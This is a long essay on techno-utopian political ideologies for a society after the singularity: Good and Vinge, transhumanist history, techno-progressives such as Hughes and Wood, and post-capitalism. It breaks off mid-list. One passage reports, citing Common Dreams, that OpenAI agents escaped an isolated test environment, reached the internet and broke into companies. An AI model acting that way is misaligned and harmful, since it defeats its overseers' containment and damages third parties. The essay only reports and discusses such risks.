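# Techno-utopian political ideologies for a society after the singularity

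## What these ideologies are and where they came from

Supporters of techno-utopian political ideologies expect technology to lift most of the limits people have always lived under, including scarcity, compulsory work, disease and, in some versions, death, and they propose how to run the society that results. The modern ideologies date from the 1920s, when left-wing British scientists wrote about taking control of human evolution. Since the 1990s, most supporters have instead started from the expected arrival of machines far more intelligent than humans. They include socialists, social democrats, libertarians and the heads of several AI companies, and they agree on little except that the change will be very large.

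### Singularity, superintelligence and post-scarcity

The singularity is the supposed point at which self-improving AI changes society so fast that earlier experience is no guide. The idea depends on superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than the best humans, or large organisations of humans, across nearly all intellectual work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is less demanding, and means AI that can do the full range of cognitive work a human can. The gap between the two depends partly on how they are defined. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets a very high standard for superintelligence. Such a system would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had ten years to work on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and would do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. AlphaGo, which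 beat the best human players of the board game Go, does not qualify because it excels in only one domain.

In 1951 the British computing pioneer Alan Turing expected that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control (Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The best-known argument that this might happen suddenly is by the British mathematician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than any human could, the better machine could do the same again, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave humans far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided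 it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also thought that human survival depended on building one early.

Whether the loop amounts to an explosion depends on its speed. Let x stand for the capability of the AI systems in use. If AI helps research only enough to keep capability growing at a constant percentage rate, then dx/dt = kx and growth is exponential, which is fast but finite on any given date. If the growth rate rises in proportion to x, then dx/dt = kx², which gives x(t) = x₀/(1 − kx₀t), and x goes to infinity at the finite time t = 1/(kx₀). Only this second pattern, hyperbolic growth, contains a singularity in the mathematical sense. Genewein and colleagues regard sustained hyperbolic growth as a strong assumption, because frictions in finite systems usually slow growth into an S-curve long before the critical date. They add that nobody knows where those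 frictions set in for AI research, and that people now use "singularity" for any very rapid take-off, even a finite one.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge applied the word "singularity" to Good's intelligence explosion. John von Neumann had spoken in the 1950s of an approaching singularity in human affairs, but he seems to have had ordinary technical progress in mind. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) treated superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. He wrote that such intelligence could come from AI, from computer networks that "wake up", from very close links between people and computers, or from biological improvement of the brain, and that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He held that no government could prevent it, because each advance in automation brings so much economic and military advantage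 that a law against it would only ensure that someone else got there first. He thought people could still choose how to set it off, as with an avalanche, though he admitted that the right push may not be obvious.

Much of the later disagreement goes back to this claim about competition. People who accept it will try to prepare for the singularity or reach it before their rivals, while people who doubt it have reason to work for treaties and limits.

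Post-scarcity is a condition in which most goods are so cheap that nobody needs to ration them by price or work. AI is relevant because labour, including the labour of inventing and managing, makes up much of what goods cost. Under assumptions that Genewein and colleagues consider conservative, the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls to a quarter of its level every year, so a task costing $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. That would make a great deal of cognitive work nearly free, but it would not by itself produce more land, copper or electricity. Predictions of abundance in everything therefore need further assumptions about robots and energy.

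By December 2026, according to Genewein and colleagues, AI systems had proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing, converted a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the core of the Linux operating system. AI systems also help build their successors. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents complete 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

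Good's loop has therefore begun, but its speed is hard to establish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied it at one company in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress there, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Outsiders cannot check the figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Newsroom America also reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

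Political programmes that once circulated on mailing lists now have the attention of companies and governments. Genewein and colleagues observe that within a decade AGI has gone from far-fetched speculation to a concrete target for many of the largest AI organisations. OpenAI wants a rule requiring laboratories to publish signs that AI is speeding up AI development. A government that has to decide whether to license, slow down, tax or own such systems needs some view of the society it is aiming at, and these ideologies offer competing ones.

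### Forecasts and ideologies

Political scientists use the word "ideology" neutrally to mean a connected set of beliefs about how people ought to arrange society. It differs from a forecast, which is a claim about what will happen that events can refute. An ideology for a society after the singularity consists mainly of beliefs about who should own the machines, who should govern, and whose interests count.

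Good's (1962) short essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* contains both a prediction about intelligent machines and a view on who should control them. Good argued that the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with that of a human baby would then cost many times more, and one with that of the baby Newton only a little more again. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger one. He guessed that this would all happen in 1978. He also thought there should eventually be only one such machine, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one first, the two machines would presumably hold a summit by satellite and decide to join together, which he described as a possible route to world government.

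The date was wrong, but that does not refute the proposal, whose merits depend on whether one shared machine is safer than several rival ones and whether anyone would have good reason to trust the United Nations with it.

Still, every programme depends partly on forecasts. A plan for distributing the output of automated factories has little use if automation stalls. A world authority over AI looks less urgent if AGI turns out to be what Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call a normal technology, with effects no larger than those of the internet and slow enough for societies to adapt. Genewein and colleagues treat that outcome as a realistic possibility. Evidence can therefore weaken an ideology by showing that the circumstances it was meant for are unlikely, even where it cannot settle what people ought to want.

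### From Haldane to the World Transhumanist Association

In *Cosmos-Politanism*, the political theorists Duncan Bell and Apolline Taillandier (2024) trace these ideologies back through transhumanism, the view that humans should use technology to exceed their biological limits. They begin with scientists whom the First World War had convinced that nationalism and modern weapons could not safely coexist. This is a generation earlier than most historians begin, since they treat transhumanism as a product of the years after 1945.

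J. B. S. Haldane, a geneticist who came back from the First World War a socialist, published *Daedalus* in 1924. He wrote that politics had always had to find institutions that suited human character, but that selective breeding might one day change character as quickly as institutions. He expected embryos to grow outside the womb and wanted men and women judged superior to supply them, which would produce a smaller, more intelligent population. A body such as the League of Nations would coordinate the work. J. D. Bernal, a crystallographer and Marxist, went further in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929). His future humans would spend 60 to 120 years in ordinary bodies, dancing, writing poetry and making love. They would then exchange their organs for mechanical parts, connect their brains electrically and merge into group minds that hardly ever died. Most people would move to colonies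 in hollowed-out asteroids, and Earth might become a "human zoo" managed so skilfully that its inhabitants never noticed. Both men thought capitalism had to be abolished and looked to the Soviet Union for a model of how to organise society scientifically.

Eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children, appears in most of this early writing. Haldane attacked the eugenicists of his day for passing off class and racial inequality as biology, but wanted to prevent the births of the one per cent he considered inefficient.

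Julian Huxley's programme also rested on eugenics, though its politics were different. Huxley was a biologist, an anti-communist and the first Director-General of UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture. He popularised the word transhumanism in the 1950s. He was a liberal internationalist who relied on schools, mass media, scientific exchange and birth control to produce a single world culture that might later support political unity. In 1938 he signed a call for a democratic world federation under British leadership, and he never seriously questioned the ranking of peoples into advanced and backward.

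F. M. Esfandiary, an Iranian-American novelist and former diplomat who later renamed himself FM-2030, gave computers a central role in techno-utopian politics. His manifesto *UpWingers* appeared in 1973, and the small New York group that took its name wanted a politics beyond left and right. He expected computer networks to let everyone take part directly in every decision, until government had no function left, and solar energy to end scarcity. He also expected privacy, private property, the family and the nation to become obsolete. Libertarians liked his hostility to the state, but one reviewer complained of "outdated socialist economic views". He did, however, want public control of reproduction. He thought it primitive to leave such decisions to individuals and proposed a United Nations centre to select cells for future children.

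In 1988 Max More and Tom W. Bell, then students in California, started the magazine *Extropy* and launched extropianism, a libertarian, pro-market form of transhumanism. Ten years later a group that included the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to make room for other political views, including the left-liberal ones associated with the sociologist James Hughes. Bostrom wanted states to subsidise beneficial enhancements and outlaw harmful ones. He also wrote about existential risk, the risk that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose most of its potential, and these ideas brought transhumanism into public policy. Duncan Bell and Apolline Taillandier connect his work with more than $300 million of philanthropic investment in AI safety since 2015, and in part with wider debates about how governments should avert global risks from AI.

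By this account, transhumanism moved over the century from socialism to liberalism, its centre moved from Britain to the United States, and computing joined biology as a central technology. The evidence is a close reading of six men's writings, chosen partly because later transhumanists and scholars count these men as founders, so it supports a claim about that canon. It does not cover Russian and French transhumanists, or left-wing writers who care about automated production but have no particular wish to redesign the body. The shift therefore does not show that socialist versions of techno-utopianism died out.

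Bell and Taillandier also find three traits shared by the socialists and liberals in this line. First, most of them put remaking human nature before reforming institutions. This fits the extropians well but others only loosely, since Haldane and Bernal also wanted to abolish capitalism and Bostrom has written detailed proposals for states. The second trait, vanguardism, is the belief that an enlightened elite should lead social change on behalf of everyone, and it fits the group better. Bernal expected an "aristocracy of scientific intelligence", More took economic success as a sign of moral superiority, and Bostrom considered handing the highest decisions to a superintelligent machine. The third is a cosmopolitanism that ranks humanity, or its descendants, above nations and extends into space, hence the pun in the title *Cosmos-Politanism*. Huxley is the exception on space, because he thought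 the Earth's limited surface helped to unite mankind.

Bell and Taillandier conclude that most of these thinkers hoped for a world in which politics as we know it would no longer exist. The political disagreements among present-day positions are clear, and four questions cover most of them. The answers below are the usual ones, though people who hold the same position often differ.

| Position | Who owns the machines? | Who rules? | Who counts as a citizen? | How fast to go? |
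|---|---|---|---|---|
| Techno-progressive | Private and public owners under regulation, with wide sharing of the benefits | Democratic governments and stronger international bodies | Every person, including non-human beings with the mind of a person | Forward, as regulators make each step safe |
| Post-capitalist | The public, through common or state ownership | Democratic institutions that also direct the economy | Everyone, with or without a job | Fast, to automate as much work as possible |
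| Libertarian | Private individuals and firms | Markets and private contracts, with a minimal state or none | Anyone able to own property and make contracts | As fast as individuals choose |
| Right-accelerationist | Whichever firms win the competition | Competition, or in some versions a ruler who runs the state like a company | Humans have no guaranteed priority over machines | As fast as possible |
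| Single-authority | The authority, or those who set its goals | One decision-making agency at the highest level | Whoever the authority's goals take into account | Slowly enough to get those goals right |
| Pluralist | Many separate owners | Many centres of power, none able to dominate the rest | People with very different ways of life, possibly alongside digital minds | At a pace that defences and institutions can match |
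| Posthuman | Open; some holders want digital minds to own themselves | Posthumans, alone or together with humans | Digital and posthuman minds as well as humans | Holders divide between haste and settling rights first |
| Corporate | The companies that build them, with some share of the gains for the public | Existing governments, in cooperation with the companies | Today's human citizens | Onward, with safety tests along the way |

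## Techno-progressivism: democratic control and equal access

Techno-progressives believe that technology frees people when democratic institutions regulate it and share its benefits and risks fairly. The position began among transhumanists who disliked the movement's free-market politics, and James Hughes was one of the first to set it out in full. In *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0*, Hughes (2002) observed that most transhumanists had until recently been libertarians, so people who defended biotechnology had little to say about equality, while people who cared about equality had come to distrust technology. Nineteenth-century socialists were generally enthusiastic about science and industry, but Hughes thought that Nazi eugenics, the atomic bomb and the environmental movement had turned their successors against both. He wanted the left to regain its earlier optimism.

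He expected biotechnology to add a new dimension to politics, alongside disputes over economics and culture. Transhumanists would stand at one end and those he called bio-Luddites at the other. The bio-Luddites included both conservative Christians opposed to embryo research and left-wing campaigners against gene patents. He first called his own position "democratic transhumanism", but he and his allies later preferred "technoprogressive".

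### Persons, bodies and public provision

Hughes bases rights on personhood, meaning the mental capacities of a person, whatever the being's species. Hughes (2006) argued that human rights have no genetic basis. In his view, great apes meet many of the criteria for membership of a political community, whereas a fetus or a brain-dead patient is human but not a person. In the society he wants, humans, posthumans and intelligent animals would all be citizens. The criterion is hard to apply in borderline cases because someone has to decide how much mental capacity is enough, and people with advanced dementia could be denied rights as a result.

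Hughes also wanted "morphological freedom", the freedom to change one's body, including its abilities, weight, gender and racial features. A right to change implies a right to stay as one is, and Dale Carrico, an American critic of technology who was then an ally, worked out this half of the idea more carefully. In *Technocentrism, Technophilia, and Technophobia*, a 2005 post on his blog Amor Mundi, Carrico argued that citizens may acquire or keep any trait that leaves them able to give recognisable consent, and gave deafness and mild autism as examples. He chose a weaker standard than "optimal" health because a strict one would push everybody towards the same body. Hughes was less cautious and wanted parents to be able to guarantee their children capacities equal to those of other children. He also expected bodily change to reduce oppression based on disability, weight, gender and race to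 a matter of taste. Disabled people who think prejudice is the problem would be unlikely to welcome a remedy that changes them instead.

Public provision separates this programme most sharply from the libertarian one. Hughes feared that the wealthy would buy healthier, stronger, more intelligent and longer-lived children, which would turn an economic class into a biological one. He therefore wanted national health insurance to cover genetic choice and enhancement. In *Citizen Cyborg*, Hughes (2004) presented the programme as a third way between conservatives such as Leon Kass and Francis Fukuyama, who wanted to restrain biotechnology, and enthusiasts who wanted no limits on it.

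Hughes admitted that he could not prove to libertarians that social democracy works better than a free market, because the comparison is between real states and perfect markets that nobody has observed. He argued instead from what libertarian transhumanists already believed. They feared catastrophes from nanotechnology, engineered organisms and AI, and no insurance policy covers the accidental destruction of the biosphere, so governments would have to prevent them. They wanted the public to tolerate radical technologies, but a frightened public that could choose only between no rules and a ban might well choose the ban. As posthumans, they would be a small minority and need a state that protects minorities.

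Hughes's last argument concerned Friedrich Hayek, the economist who praised markets as an order that nobody had designed. Transhumanists want to replace undirected evolution with design, so Hughes thought it inconsistent of them to admire the market for being undirected. This argument is weak, since a person can consistently believe that people design medicines well and economies badly. His argument about catastrophes was more effective, because he could point out that even the extropian Max More had already moved away from libertarianism and accepted preventive government policies.

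### From the 2009 split to the Paris declaration

Techno-progressives had allies among ordinary transhumanists. Hughes surveyed the World Transhumanist Association in 2003, 2005 and 2007, and reports in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* (2012) that left-wing members outnumbered conservatives and libertarians by two to one. By 2007, 16 per cent called themselves technoprogressive. In *Transhumanist politics, 1700 to the near future*, an essay from April 2009, Hughes still thought the anti-statist right was losing influence because transhumanists who worried about catastrophes were turning to regulation.

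Three years later Hughes gave a very different account. In 2009, he wrote, libertarians and singularitarians (people who think a singularity is likely and desirable, and want to make it go well) campaigned to take over the association's board. They pushed out the left in favour of allies such as Patri Friedman, who promotes self-governing settlements at sea. They then came to dominate the movement with philanthropic money from Peter Thiel, a billionaire investor with libertarian views. Left and libertarian members had worked together until 2008 because both thought the new politics of the body mattered as much as the old politics of the economy. Hughes believes the financial crisis gave the left a reason to reconsider this.

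Hughes had been the association's executive director and was on the losing side, so this is a participant's account. It is consistent with his earlier essay if the essay described the members' opinions and this account describes control of the board and the money. The left lost control despite having most of the members, which is a discouraging precedent for people who hope to bring much richer organisations under democratic control.

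The techno-progressives already had their own organization, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), which Hughes and Nick Bostrom founded in 2005. In November 2014 a small group met during the Transvision conference in Paris and wrote the Technoprogressive Declaration. Hughes (2014), in *Technoprogressive Declaration*, names the drafters as himself, Amon Twyman of the Institute for Social Futurism, David Wood of the London Futurists, and members of the French transhumanist association Technoprog. Twyman (2014), in *Transvision 2014, the Technoprogressive Declaration, & the ISF*, recalls a salon-style meeting on a Friday night, after which his institute and Technoprog signed without hesitation.

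The Technoprogressive Declaration calls the world unacceptably unequal and dangerous, and expects emerging technologies to make it dramatically better or worse. Its core commitment is that people need both technological progress and democracy to free themselves from their constraints. It therefore urges transhumanists to join other movements for freedom and social justice, point them to technologies they overlook, and insist on good regulation and universal access. Starting from individual self-determination, it seeks six groups of allies: organisations of workers and the unemployed, and campaigners for reproductive rights, drug-law reform, disability rights, sexual and gender minorities, and digital rights.

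The Technoprogressive Declaration calls on governments to spend far more on research into ageing and to give everyone the resulting therapies. It also calls for faster approval of drugs and devices, and for an end to the distinction between therapy and enhancement. Public health services decide what to pay for largely by asking whether a patient is ill, so without that distinction they would need another way to limit their budgets. The declaration expects machines to destroy more jobs than they create, and it proposes to free everyone from the necessity of toil through a guaranteed income, healthcare and lifelong education. It would extend rights to all persons, "human or not". It also promises work with movements that aim to reduce existential risks, and looks to cooperation between countries to meet such threats. It does not say who should own the technologies or which bodies should regulate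 them.

In November 2017, participants at a Transvision conference in Brussels renewed the Declaration and agreed on ten clarifications, which Wood published on his blog, dw2. Two of these soften the original. The signatories now rejected only a "hard" distinction between therapy and enhancement, and they added that hard work, as opposed to toil, brings personal and social benefits. They also said much more about democracy, including a free press, independent judges, regular accountability for politicians and peaceful transfers of power. They thought regulation should be adaptive and agile, and they were ready to extend personhood to animals and synthetic life forms as technology makes these more sentient.

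### Goertzel's budget

In *Technoprogressive Political Platform for the USA*, Goertzel (2015), an AI researcher who expects a singularity, tried to turn technoprogressive principles into policy for one country. He wanted the state to allow as much individual freedom as society can safely bear, give basic support to all humans and eventually posthumans, maintain an environment in which humans and posthumans can live together, and directly advance science and technology. He described the first three aims as a socially permissive democratic socialism and thought the traditional left neglected the fourth.

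He wanted so much public science because, in his view, government money had paid for most fundamental breakthroughs, while companies turned them into products and passed the profits to shareholders. He proposed higher taxes on wealthy people and corporations to recover some of those profits. His plan would have raised the federal budget from about $4 trillion to $8 trillion a year, half of the country's GDP at the time. Of the extra $4 trillion, $2 trillion would go to a new National Science and Technology Administration with seven main divisions, each receiving $250 billion: biology, nanotechnology, computing, AI and robotics, clean energy, well-being and space. About $1 trillion would go towards a basic income of $11,000 per citizen, $500 billion to foreign aid, $400 billion to education and $100 billion to alternatives to the present financial system. Citizens would vote directly on some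 of the research spending.

Goertzel called these figures rough, and the basic income does not fit them. Paying $11,000 to some 300 million citizens costs over $3 trillion, so more than $2 trillion, over half of his starting budget, would have to come out of existing programmes. His comparison with Sweden, whose budget he put at about 50 per cent of GDP, is also misleading. That figure includes local government spending, while the US federal budget leaves out much of what states and cities spend.

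The platform is still useful for showing what the Declaration might cost, and it contains a clear argument for public over private control. Goertzel thought governments were far from perfect, but he trusted them more than large corporations and considered them easier to reform. He wanted to prevent corporations from steering the most important technologies, but they have continued to steer AI.

### The programme meets advanced AI

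Hughes returned to the Declaration after the American election of November 2024, when he and the political consultant Eli Zupnick began working out policies for what they saw as a struggle against fascism. In IEET's *The Technoprogressive Agenda After Fascism*, Hughes combines a more militant, redistributive social democracy with urgency about new technologies and with the American "abundance" movement, whose members want governments to build things instead of only regulating them. He argues for democratic control of AI partly on the basis of labour. Companies made large language models out of the writing of billions of people, so he thinks those people deserve a say in how the models work and a share of the profits. He regards the European Union's AI rules as a good start, and would also experiment with public ownership of the most powerful models or with treating them as public utilities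 with fair access for everyone.

By May 2026 IEET (2026) was also promoting "universal basic compute", which would widen access to AI, and publicising an argument that the left should democratise AI instead of fighting data centres. Hughes was defending government by algorithm in talks, arguing that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased human institutions. His argument holds only where citizens can inspect and change the algorithms, which is why he pairs the idea with redistribution and wider access.

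Techno-progressives disagree about how fast to develop AI. Hughes lists AGI among the "moonshots" that public investment could speed up, alongside reversing ageing and exploring space. In *2026 in memes*, Wood (2026) considers a global pause on new frontier models the only reliable route to a good future. Both men helped to draft the Declaration, and both positions are compatible with it, since the Declaration calls for technological progress and less existential risk without saying what to do if the two conflict.

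In September 2026 Wood published the most detailed set of techno-progressive principles so far. He starts from two premises, that technology can transform human life and that flourishing depends on institutions and culture, and derives thirty principles in four groups:

- **Purpose** concerns whose interests matter. Societies should share the gains from technology broadly and promptly, leave people real control over their own lives, treat no group as expendable, and give moral weight to any being that can suffer, possibly including AI systems.
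- **Evidence** concerns what to believe. Decision-makers should state their assumptions, attach probabilities to forecasts, check them against what happens, disclose conflicts of interest and protect whistleblowers.
- **Governance** concerns who holds power. Scrutiny should increase with power, decisions should stay close to the people they affect unless the consequences spread further, and no system should gain irreversible authority over humanity merely because it is more intelligent.
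- **Caution** concerns decisions whose harm may be permanent. Developers should meet a higher burden of proof as the possible catastrophe grows, and everyone should prefer steps that can be undone, while also counting the cost of delay.

One of Wood's cautionary principles is that developers of the most dangerous technologies should build in safety from the beginning, because these technologies might escape during testing. Common Dreams' *The AI Emergency Is Already Here* reports such an escape in 2026, when OpenAI agents got out of a supposedly isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into several companies.

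Most of the principles are easy to accept, partly because Wood does not rank them. He says they are not an algorithm and that people should weigh them together and explain their reasons. Two people could accept all thirty and still disagree about his call for a pause, because one gives more weight to the burden of proof and the other to the diseases that a delay would leave uncured.

Enforcement is a larger difficulty. Wood warns that powerful organisations will resist reasonable limits, and that ethical agreement cannot replace the power to impose them. In an earlier version, dw2's *Design commitments for trustworthy technoprogressive governance* (2026), he treats as an open research question how trustworthy institutions could gain enough influence before power shifts irreversibly elsewhere. Automation may reduce the tax revenue that governments depend on and the bargaining power that citizens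 depend on, so he wants reform while existing institutions still have authority. To test how urgent reform is, he suggests watching for falling entry-level recruitment in occupations exposed to AI, output that grows while wages do not, and regulators that depend on money from the companies they oversee. He has not yet set the thresholds at which these signs would count as a warning.

### Would majorities forbid enhancement?

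Ronald Bailey, science correspondent of the libertarian magazine Reason, shares Hughes's enthusiasm for enhancement but objects to putting it to a vote. In *Trans-Human Expressway*, his review of *Citizen Cyborg*, he accused Hughes of "fetishizing democratic decision-making". Bailey argued that liberal democracy began as an effort to keep questions about the ultimate meaning of life out of politics. He concluded that citizens have no more business deciding on each other's use of technologies of birth and death than on each other's sex lives, reading or recreational drugs.

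Bailey supported this with examples from the social democracies that Hughes admired. Germany, Austria and Norway banned the creation of embryonic stem cell lines, and Britain outlawed several kinds of embryo testing, while such private research remained legal in the United States. Hughes wanted the United Nations to have its own taxes, a standing army and worldwide power to regulate technology, but its members had just voted for a resolution against forms of human cloning. Bailey also pointed out that elected American politicians, not corporations, had ordered the sterilisation of tens of thousands of people.

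The examples show that majorities do sometimes forbid what transhumanists want, but Bailey exaggerated the pattern. He listed Britain among countries that outlawed stem cell research and the cloning of embryos for medical purposes, although British regulators had licensed scientists to clone human embryos for research in 2004. The British case supports Hughes's 2002 argument that credible regulation would reassure the public enough to prevent bans. The United States was not a refuge either, since the Bush administration was then campaigning to make research on cloned embryos a crime.

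Bailey refined the argument in a 2009 paper which, in George Dvorsky's summary, says that liberal societies should tolerate transhumanism as a "reasonable comprehensive doctrine", political philosophy's term for a whole outlook on life that others can live alongside without sharing. In *Ronald Bailey Argues for Transhumanism at the Washington Post*, he again held that individuals should make these choices for themselves. Hughes (2009), in *TechnoProgressive Biopolitics and Human Enhancement*, agrees that individuals have a right to control their own bodies, brains and reproduction, but thinks they need a democratic state to secure it. A right against interference protects people who can already pay for an enhancement. Hughes wants public money for those who cannot, and taxpayers will expect a vote on what they fund. Bailey and Hughes could agree on a constitutional bar against outright bans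 but would still disagree about subsidies and safety rules.

Techno-progressives have moved towards Bailey's position on safety rules. In 2002 Hughes wanted developers to prove that enhancements were safe before anyone used them. Goertzel later called for substantial deregulation of medicine, and IEET now wants lighter rules, especially for enhancement and longevity therapies. The question remains unsettled among techno-progressives. In *Technoprogressive Worldbuilding*, a recorded discussion from IEET's 2026 summer course, Hughes and McDermant were still weighing a patient's freedom to try unapproved treatments against the case for oversight by the American drug regulator.

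Bailey's principle gives much less guidance about advanced AI. A person who takes a longevity drug mainly affects themselves, but a company that trains a powerful model may change the jobs and security of people who never use it. Even under Bailey's own division between private and public matters, these people have a claim to be consulted.

### Does the programme need transhumanism?

Carrico objected from the left, as a former ally. In 2005 he had campaigned as a techno-progressive for a basic income, universal healthcare and a democratic world federation, but by 2007 he was arguing on IEET's own website that some of his fellow campaigners' hopes were dangerous. In *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology*, Carrico (2007) called it fundamentally undemocratic to believe that technology will become god-like or make people so. In a summary published in P2P Foundation's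 *The necessary critique of transhumanism*, he wrote that such talk draws on panic in people who feel powerless and greed in people who imagine themselves all-powerful, and makes complicated choices about technology look simple.

Carrico criticized Hughes in Amor Mundi's *James Hughes Flogs for Robot Cult* (2009). Hughes had defended transhumanism by pointing to members who supported a basic income, and had treated believers in the singularity as a subculture. Carrico replied that only a tiny minority of transhumanists cared about a basic income, while an overwhelming majority believed in some version of the singularity.

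More fundamentally, Carrico argued that nobody can be for "technology in general", because political decisions determine which devices people build and who benefits from them. So a movement that welcomes both socialists and anarcho-capitalists because they all like technology has no common programme and will tend to serve those who already have power. Debates about designer babies and nanorobots also crowd out discussion of the safety and availability of existing treatments. Anyone can support medical research, fair access and reproductive choice without joining a transhumanist organisation.

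Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, replied that Carrico had mistaken a fault of some transhumanists for transhumanism itself. In *Non-Superlative Religious Ideologies* (2009), Cannon agreed that exaggerated and deterministic claims are nonsense and do practical harm, but denied that transhumanism depends on them. Hughes's surveys give Cannon limited support. They show that the movement's members lean left, so Carrico seems to exaggerate in describing it as full of market libertarians, but they measure political labels and provide little evidence about support for a basic income. Hughes also reports that only a minority of transhumanists expected a singularity by 2050. This doesn't refute Carrico's main claim, because someone who expects one in 2100 still believes in it.

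Carrico was right that the alliance was weak. By Hughes's own account, it broke up that same year over economics, and the side with the most money won. After twenty years of defending transhumanism against charges of selfishness and elitism, Wood wrote in September 2026 that he was close to accepting that the battle was lost. He now prefers to promote techno-progressivism under its own name.

Carrico's view of AI has held up less well. In the comments under his 2009 post, he dismissed fears of machine overlords as bunkum and thought such talk only prevented sensible discussion of software regulation. In 2026 the writer in Common Dreams, a lifelong campaigner against war and racism, called the race to build ever more powerful AI the most urgent threat humanity faces, counted extinction among the dangers, and asked unions and civil-rights groups to make democratic control of AI a central demand.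 The writer evidently reached Hughes's conclusion without his transhumanism, as Carrico said progressives could, but did so by taking seriously the kind of forecast Carrico wanted to keep out of politics.

Many on the left still agree with Carrico about the forecasts. According to Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, several leading left-wing magazines treat language models as mere predictors of the next word, and Senator Bernie Sanders is unusual on the American left in warning about what more advanced systems might do. IEET has begun to seek support among elected politicians and candidates. It counts the California congressman Ro Khanna and the congressional candidate Alex Bores as emerging techno-progressives because of their proposals on taxation, public wealth and wider access to AI.

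## A post-capitalist society of automated abundance

Techno-progressives would keep a market economy, regulate it and share its proceeds. Post-capitalists think full automation would make such an economy unworkable, because markets need scarce goods to sell and wage earners to buy them. Aaron Bastani, a co-founder of the British left-wing outlet Novara Media, gave this position its best-known name in his book *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019). Socialist Standard (2022) quotes his definition of communism as a society without work or scarcity, in which "labour and leisure blend into one another". He took the word "communism" from Marx's higher phase of communist society, in which people would contribute according to their abilities and receive according to their needs.

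### From free copies to common ownership

Bastani thinks Marx was right about the end of capitalism but expected it too early. He divides history by three "disruptions": farming, the Industrial Revolution and now information technology. According to Quillette's review of *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019), he believes only information technology makes it possible, and necessary, to leave capitalism behind, because it replaces scarcity with "extreme supply".

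The economic reasoning starts with digital goods such as software, which can cost a lot to create but almost nothing to copy. If F is the cost of setting up production and c the cost of each extra unit, then q units cost F + cq, or F/q + c each. Competition pushes the price down towards c, and a firm selling at that price never recovers F. Automation would also lower c for physical goods by removing wages from it. As c approaches zero, so does the competitive price. Prices ration goods by excluding people who cannot or will not pay, so goods with a price of zero would no longer be rationed in this way.

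Competition pushes prices down toward the cost of making one more unit, but firms can escape this by becoming monopolies. A patent or a dominant platform lets them charge well above that cost, which turns away customers they could have served for almost nothing. Meanwhile, automation removes the wages through which most people now get their share of what the economy makes. The machines could then supply everyone, but few people would have money to buy anything. Post-capitalists conclude that society must own the machines in common and distribute their output.

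This conclusion does not quite follow. A government could leave the machines in private hands, tax their owners and pay everybody an income, much as Goertzel proposed. Common ownership is better than this only if rich owners would use their wealth to resist the taxes, so the case for common ownership depends more on power than on prices. This is a problem for Bastani because *Aaron Bastani, 'Fully Automated Luxury Communism'*, a review in Theory, Culture & Society, says he lacks a theory of power.

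The claim about costs is also too strong, because automation does not create more land or minerals, and their owners could charge more as automated factories competed for them. This could give post-capitalists a better argument than the one about free copies, because a growing share of income would go to people who merely owned land or minerals.

Wages may also last longer than Bastani expects. In *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, the literary scholars Boucher and McAvan (2026) cite the media theorist Christian Fuchs, who found that the number of employees worldwide rose from 2.3 billion to 3.4 billion between 1991 and 2022, despite rapid automation. Boucher and McAvan expect AI to make intellectual work cheaper without permanently replacing it. Between 1991 and 2022, machines took over some tasks but left people plenty of others, so Fuchs's figures cannot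 show what would happen once AI could do all of them. They do suggest that capitalism has no steady tendency to abolish jobs. A left-wing critique published by the P2P Foundation (2016) likewise argued that capitalism "will not automate itself out of existence" and is more likely to produce a deskilled workforce that depends on it.

### Left accelerationism and its four demands

Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams avoid part of this objection because they treat full automation as a political goal. They are the main theorists of left accelerationism, the view that the left should speed up technological change to get beyond capitalism. According to Cunningham's *A Marxist Heresy*, the critic Benjamin Noys coined the word "accelerationism" in 2010 as an insult for ideas he opposed, and Williams and Srnicek adopted it in their *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013).

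Williams and Srnicek wrote the manifesto partly against Nick Land, the philosopher behind right-wing accelerationism, who expected capitalism to reach a singularity through its speed alone. They replied that capitalism moves fast only within fixed limits, and that it wastes technology on patent wars and slightly better gadgets. They wanted to take over its infrastructure and adapt it to common ends. They denied being techno-utopians because they thought technology could help people win social conflicts but not end them.

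Williams and Srnicek had little patience with protest camps and decisions by general assembly. Their manifesto defines democracy by its goal, which they call collective self-mastery, and allows for secrecy and exclusion in effective politics. This is risky because a leadership can always claim that the people have not yet mastered themselves, whereas voters can tell whether an election took place. They wanted a "collectively controlled" central authority alongside looser networks, but did not explain how the collective would control it.

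In *Inventing the Future* (2015), Srnicek and Williams turned this outlook into a programme and dropped the label. Srnicek explained, in a remark quoted on Kris Yotam's wiki's page on *Inventing the Future*, that accelerationism had become too popular a word, and that "we don't just want everything to go faster, anyway". The programme has four demands:

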